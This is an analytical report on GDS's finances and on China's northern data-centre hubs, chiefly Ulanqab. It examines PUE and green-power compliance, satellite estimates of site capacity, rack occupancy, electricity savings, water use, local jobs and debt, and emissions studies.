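Profits were weaker than orders. Third-quarter revenue rose 10.1% to 3.18 billion yuan, but GDS made a net loss of 5.5 million yuan for its ordinary shareholders, according to 中金在线's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026). A year earlier it had made a profit of 712 million yuan. GDS sold a group of data centres to a property trust in July 2025 and probably recorded a large one-off gain that quarter, so the comparison overstates the decline.

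Gross profit, a better guide to the underlying business, fell by 2%, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA, roughly profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was 43.4% of revenue, down 3.1 percentage points from a year earlier, according to the broker Daiwa's figures in 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026).

Sean attributes lower margins at GDS and VNET, a Chinese competitor, to power costs. GDS had also attributed the fall in its second-quarter gross margin, from 23.8% to 21.5%, to utility costs growing as a share of revenue. That share can grow even if electricity prices don't rise, because customers fill their racks and draw more power or because rents fall. Newman expected revenue per square metre to be 3% lower at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. Electricity now visibly affects GDS's profits, which makes cheap power in places such as Ulanqab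 more valuable to the company.

### Why company averages cannot show that a campus complies

GDS's new buildings in all three places must meet the hub requirements of a PUE no higher than 1.20 and at least 80% green electricity. A company-wide average is a poor test of whether they do, because it combines new campuses with older buildings in warmer cities.

Suppose an operator reports an average PUE of 1.231 and gets 60% of its electricity from green sources. Both figures miss the standards for new hub projects, but its new northern campus could still meet them. If half of its computing load were in older buildings with a PUE of 1.282 and half in the northern campus at 1.18, the average would be 1.231. The northern campus could also use 85% green electricity while the older buildings used much less. But with the same averages, the northern campus could fail both standards if the operator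 had bought most of its green power for Shanghai.

Occupancy also affects PUE, which tends to be worse while customers are still moving in because pumps, fans and power equipment use some electricity even when a building is nearly empty. GDS expects the move-in period to last about a year. A new building in Ulanqab could therefore miss the limit in its first year and meet it in its second without any change to its equipment. To judge compliance, an inspector would need the site's own electricity readings for a full year, its occupancy during that time and the green-power contracts assigned to it.

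## What outside measurements and reporting show

GDS does not publish electricity readings for individual campuses, so outsiders must rely on local statistics, satellite images and site visits. Most of this evidence comes from Ulanqab and concerns the whole city or other companies' sites. It still helps show how much of the announced capacity is real and how the building boom burdens local people.

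### How much of Ulanqab's capacity is running

Ulanqab's internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier, according to local statistics that Caixin Global reported. That is an average draw of 0.92 GW, including cooling. The figure covers the whole city, so it does not show how much any one company used.

By the end of August, Ulanqab had signed agreements for 109 projects with more than 7 million standard racks, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing* (2026). At 2.5 kilowatts each, those racks would have an IT load of more than 17.5 GW. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing* (Zhang, 2026) cites local authorities as saying that 720,000 racks had been built by October and 460,000 were in operation. Developers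 had therefore built about a tenth of the racks they had agreed to build, and 64% of those were running.

The electricity figure roughly supports the rack count. If the running racks are standard, they have an IT load of 1.15 GW when full. At a PUE of 1.2, an average draw of 0.92 GW leaves 0.77 GW for the computers, or 67% of the maximum. This is within the 60% to 80% of capacity that Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres, gives as typical power use. The comparison is only approximate because the rack count dates from October and companies kept adding racks after June.

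Most of this capacity seems to be where the planners want it. China Daily reported that in May 2026 the Horinger cluster, including its parks in Ulanqab, had 291,000 of Inner Mongolia's 315,000 petaflops of computing power. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that GDS's Ulanqab campus is also in the cluster.

### What satellite images can measure

The best-documented campus in Ulanqab belongs to VNET, a competitor of GDS. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT load and computing power equal to that of about 123,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The campus probably uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible user but labels this speculative.

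Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it gets from a photograph to a figure in megawatts. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a guide to the load inside. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. The calculation is:

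IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power takes more guesswork. Unless the company has disclosed its chips, analysts infer the type from what the likely owner has been able to buy. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, they allow 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt the AI chips use, to cover memory, networking and other parts. They divide the site's IT power by 1.74 times the power of one chip to get the number of chips, then multiply by each chip's maximum speed. For VNET the result is 2.43 × 10²⁰ eight-bit calculations a second. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so VNET's total is equivalent to about 123,000 H100s.

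Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which for VNET means between about 160 and 310 MW. The computing estimate is less certain because it also depends on the choice of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) give figures for two other northern sites. The last column below divides computing power by IT load.

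| Site | IT load | H100-equivalents | Likely chips | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | About 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | About 480 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | About 190 |

If VNET's tenant were using H20s instead, the same cooling equipment would imply about a third as much computing power.

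The official figures are also hard to reconcile with this estimate. In eight-bit calculations, VNET's campus alone would have 243,000 petaflops, more than the 190,000 that local authorities report for all of Ulanqab. The authorities may be counting 16-bit calculations, which chips typically do at about half the speed. Even then, VNET would account for nearly two-thirds of Ulanqab's computing power with less than a fifth of the city's running IT load. Either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or the official total leaves something out, so megawatts are a safer basis than petaflops for comparing these sites.

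Images are good at showing when construction happens. Workers began clearing VNET's site in March 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building opened in July 2025 and three more by December. It expects the campus to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. For the opening dates, Epoch AI assumes three months of fitting out after each building is structurally complete, but customers can take longer than that to fill the space, and GDS allows about a year.

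Images occasionally show whether equipment is in use. In December 2025, snow had settled in some of the fan openings on two buildings at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Warm air from running fans would have melted it, which suggests that those units were off. This is weak evidence of empty racks, since a data centre needs few of its fans in a Zhangbei winter.

Epoch AI's $8.4 billion cost estimate for VNET adds no independent evidence because it is the IT load multiplied by a standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. About $12 billion of that rate is for land, buildings and utilities. GDS's figure of 20 million yuan per megawatt is about $3 billion per gigawatt, so the formula probably overstates what Chinese landlords spend.

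Epoch AI does not appear to have measured any GDS campus in mainland China. Its 99 sites include two in Malaysia run by DayOne, formerly GDS's international business. The absence of GDS's mainland campuses is weak evidence about their size, because Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, from the newsletter sinocities, places a GDS facility in Zhangbei county, among the wind and solar plants built near the data centres, but gives no capacity. Anyone with high-resolution images of that site could use the same cooling method to estimate its installed capacity, but the method would not show its use of green electricity or who is paying for the space.

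### Does a 1 GW site save 5 billion yuan a year?

Cheap power is the main reason companies give for choosing Ulanqab. In *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Chen quotes Wang Zhaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's AI data centre there, as saying that electricity for data centres "of the same scale" costs 5 billion yuan a year less in Ulanqab than in other cities. Wang did not specify the scale, but Caixin Global gave the figure for a 1 GW data centre.

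A site drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, so saving 5 billion yuan requires a price gap of 0.57 yuan per kWh. Caixin Global gives Ulanqab's price as 0.30 to 0.35 yuan, so the other city would have to charge about 0.87 to 0.92 yuan, nearly three times as much. If power around Beijing costs twice as much as in Ulanqab, the saving is 2.6 to 3.1 billion yuan.

The claim is easier to defend if 1 GW refers to IT load and the comparison is with a less efficient building. With a PUE of 1.2 and power at 0.325 yuan per kWh, the Ulanqab site would pay 3.4 billion yuan a year for electricity. A site with a PUE of 1.4, paying twice that price, would spend 8.0 billion. The difference would be 4.6 billion yuan if both sites ran at full load, or 2.7 to 3.7 billion at the 60% to 80% load that Epoch AI considers typical.

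Even a saving of 2 billion yuan a year would equal a tenth of what GDS pays to build 1 GW. Electricity is also a very large part of running costs. China Mobile's AI centre in Hohhot spent about 290 million yuan on it in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses, according to a promotional release cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. GDS may not keep much of the saving, because customers pay lower rents in the remote locations.

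An academic study, *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* by Zhang, Li and Wang, was much less favourable. It modelled moving half the data-centre workload on three routes, including Beijing to Inner Mongolia, and found no net economic benefit on any of them, even with the discounted electricity that Ulanqab and other local governments offered. The main cost was building duplicate data centres in the west for work that eastern ones could already do. That is a fair objection to moving existing workloads, but it applies less to GDS's new AI customers, who need new buildings wherever they go.

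### Empty racks and the demand for AI

About 260,000 of Ulanqab's finished racks were not running in October 2026. The 64% in operation were slightly below the 65% occupancy that reports gave as a condition for the hubs in 2022. *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, cites a finding by the energy research firm BloombergNEF that more than half of China's planned data-centre capacity is in the north and northwest. BloombergNEF warns that official enthusiasm could produce the same overcapacity as in other Chinese industries.

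The counterargument is that AI has created demand that did not exist when local governments built the earlier sites. China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures cited by The Next Web. Alibaba Cloud ran out of capacity in Ulanqab after demand surged in late 2023. The 85% rise in Ulanqab's electricity use is stronger evidence of demand than either, because empty racks use very little power.

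Some empty racks are also normal in a city growing this fast. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). If customers generally take as long to move in as GDS's do, many of the 260,000 racks may already have tenants.

The 7 million planned racks are harder to justify. BloombergNEF expects China's live IT capacity to more than double in five years, while Ulanqab's signed projects would increase the city's built capacity nearly tenfold. Developers will not fill all of these projects within five years unless demand far exceeds that forecast or Ulanqab takes business from many other places.

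Beijing is trying to limit speculative building by requiring national approval for large projects before construction starts, according to BloombergNEF. This supports William Huang's account that GDS's applications for power quotas go all the way to the central government. It also suggests that developers' signed agreements with cities are a poor guide to what they will be allowed to build.

### Water

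Ulanqab is dry, and some of the methods that save electricity use a lot of water. Huxiu's opinion piece *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* ("In Ulanqab, 89 data centres compete with sheep for water", 2026) puts the city's water resources at 484 cubic metres per person, less than a quarter of the national average. Shangdu county has closed 2,008 wells since 2020 to reduce pumping by about 20 million cubic metres a year.

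Evaporative cooling sprays water onto hot pipes, which carries heat away as it evaporates. Huxiu cites Alibaba's figures of 1.799 litres of water per kWh for data centres cooled this way and 0.205 litres for those cooled by air. If both figures refer to the computers' electricity, a site with a constant 1 GW of IT load would need about 15.8 million cubic metres a year with evaporative cooling, or 1.8 million with air cooling. The evaporative total is almost as much as Shangdu saves by closing its wells.

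Defenders point out that Ulanqab is cold enough for data centres to run without evaporative cooling for much of the year. A UCloud employee told Zhang that its centre there uses air-cooled chillers and cold outdoor air, which reduces its reliance on cooling towers. The cooling method matters more as the city grows. Ulanqab has about 1.7 million residents and roughly 820 million cubic metres of water a year. If developers built all 17.5 GW and ran it at full load, air cooling would use about 4% of that water and evaporative cooling about a third.

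State efficiency rules could encourage evaporative cooling, which uses more water, because it generally improves PUE and PUE doesn't count water. Companies publish too little for outsiders to tell which cooling method is most common. Huxiu found that Tencent reported using more than 12 million tonnes of water in 2025 but didn't break the figure down by region. Kuaishou's main example of saving water in Ulanqab was a pond for collecting rain. Huxiu does not document a case of a data centre taking water from a particular herder, but it makes a good argument for publishing each site's water sources and peak daily use. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raised similar questions about water after a visit to the city.

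### Jobs, roads and debt

In October 2026 nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 computing projects in Ulanqab's high-tech zone, according to Zhang. A food vendor told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers came by every day. These construction jobs are temporary, and faster building methods could shorten them. Alibaba told Chen that its factory-made modules cut construction from the usual 6 to 12 months to 100 days.

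Lasting jobs depend on whether other businesses grow around the data centres. Zhang found a local company that ships about 200 server cabinets a day and another that labels images and speech for training AI. These firms are a better sign of lasting benefit than construction work, though two examples do not show how many residents have found permanent jobs.

The effects have had longer to appear in Guizhou, a south-western province that is also a hub. The Next Web, drawing on Agence France-Presse reporting and research by DSET, a Taiwan-based institute, reports that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. In 2024 the province had one of the heaviest debt burdens in China, ranking 30th among provinces for debt relative to revenue. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University said that data centres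 do not necessarily have a large effect on local jobs.

Residents near Guizhou's data centres gave a more favourable account. Li Xixiu said the centres had brought a main road and that neighbours could now find work nearby instead of leaving home. A shopkeeper said trade had picked up. These benefits may be real even if average wages across the province barely change. The provincial figures do not isolate the data centres' effect, because many other things influence Guizhou's wages and debts.

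Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *The "Eastern Data and Western Computing" Initiative in China*, warn that relying only on subsidies could strain local governments' finances because data centres take a long time to pay for themselves. They estimate that the programme could bring $117 billion to $172 billion in indirect economic gains by 2030. To get that range, they modelled how spending in one industry passes to its suppliers and did not measure local incomes.

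### Emissions and electricity use

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also estimate that the programme could cut the data-centre sector's emissions by 16% to 20% by 2030 and save about $53 billion in power costs. They compare a future in which data centres stay where they are with scenarios in which the programme meets its goals. Most of the benefit comes from better efficiency. If PUE did not improve, the projected saving of 361 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would fall to the 83 million tonnes from relocation.

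Relocation can increase emissions. For the route from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, Zhang, Li and Wang combined weather records, a model of cooling equipment and estimates of power line losses. They estimated that moving half the workload would save 695 million kWh a year, or 9.8%, but raise emissions by 1.16 million tonnes, or 24.9%. Inner Mongolia's coal-heavy grid emitted 917 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh in their data, compared with 661 in Beijing.

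That result depends on a questionable assumption. The study treats Beijing's data centres as receiving their electricity from Inner Mongolia when it counts losses on power lines, but uses Beijing's lower carbon figure for the electricity they consume. With Inner Mongolia's figure for both, the move would cut emissions by about 0.6 million tonnes.

The study also assumes that data centres run on average grid power, while new ones in the hubs are supposed to get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources. If about 28% of an Inner Mongolian site's electricity came from additional wind or solar generation, its emissions per kWh would match Beijing's average. The generation has to be additional because buying the output of an existing wind farm may only leave more coal power for everyone else. A plant built for a data centre is better evidence of a real reduction. Zhang describes one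 in Ulanqab, where the operator Centrin Data has a 16-kilometre line to 300 MW of wind and solar and expects to use 848 million kWh from it a year, an average of 97 MW.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a global study, models where companies could place AI data centres at the lowest cost. In the model, moving capacity reduces emissions mainly where the receiving grid is cleaner. Shifting it from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54.4 million tonnes a year, while shifting it from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million.

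Estimates of national data centre electricity use are too inconsistent to show the programme's effect. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, up 151%, which implies a starting point of about 131 billion. Yet Zhang, Duan and colleagues put consumption at 237 billion kWh in 2021, and Caixin Global reports that it could reach 700 billion by 2030. These sources must be counting different sets of facilities.

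Studies have measured real outcomes for earlier state computing centres. *Fast could be green?* compares cities with and without a national supercomputing centre before and after the centres opened, allowing for effects on neighbouring cities, and finds that the centres significantly increased carbon emissions. *The Impact of Computational Power on Environmental Sustainability* also finds added emissions, using synthetic controls, which estimate what would have happened without the new facility by combining data from several similar places. Neither evaluates East Data West Computing, and a city that gains a supercomputer will usually use more electricity even if national emissions fall. To measure the programme's effect, researchers would also have to count the emissions that eastern cities avoided.
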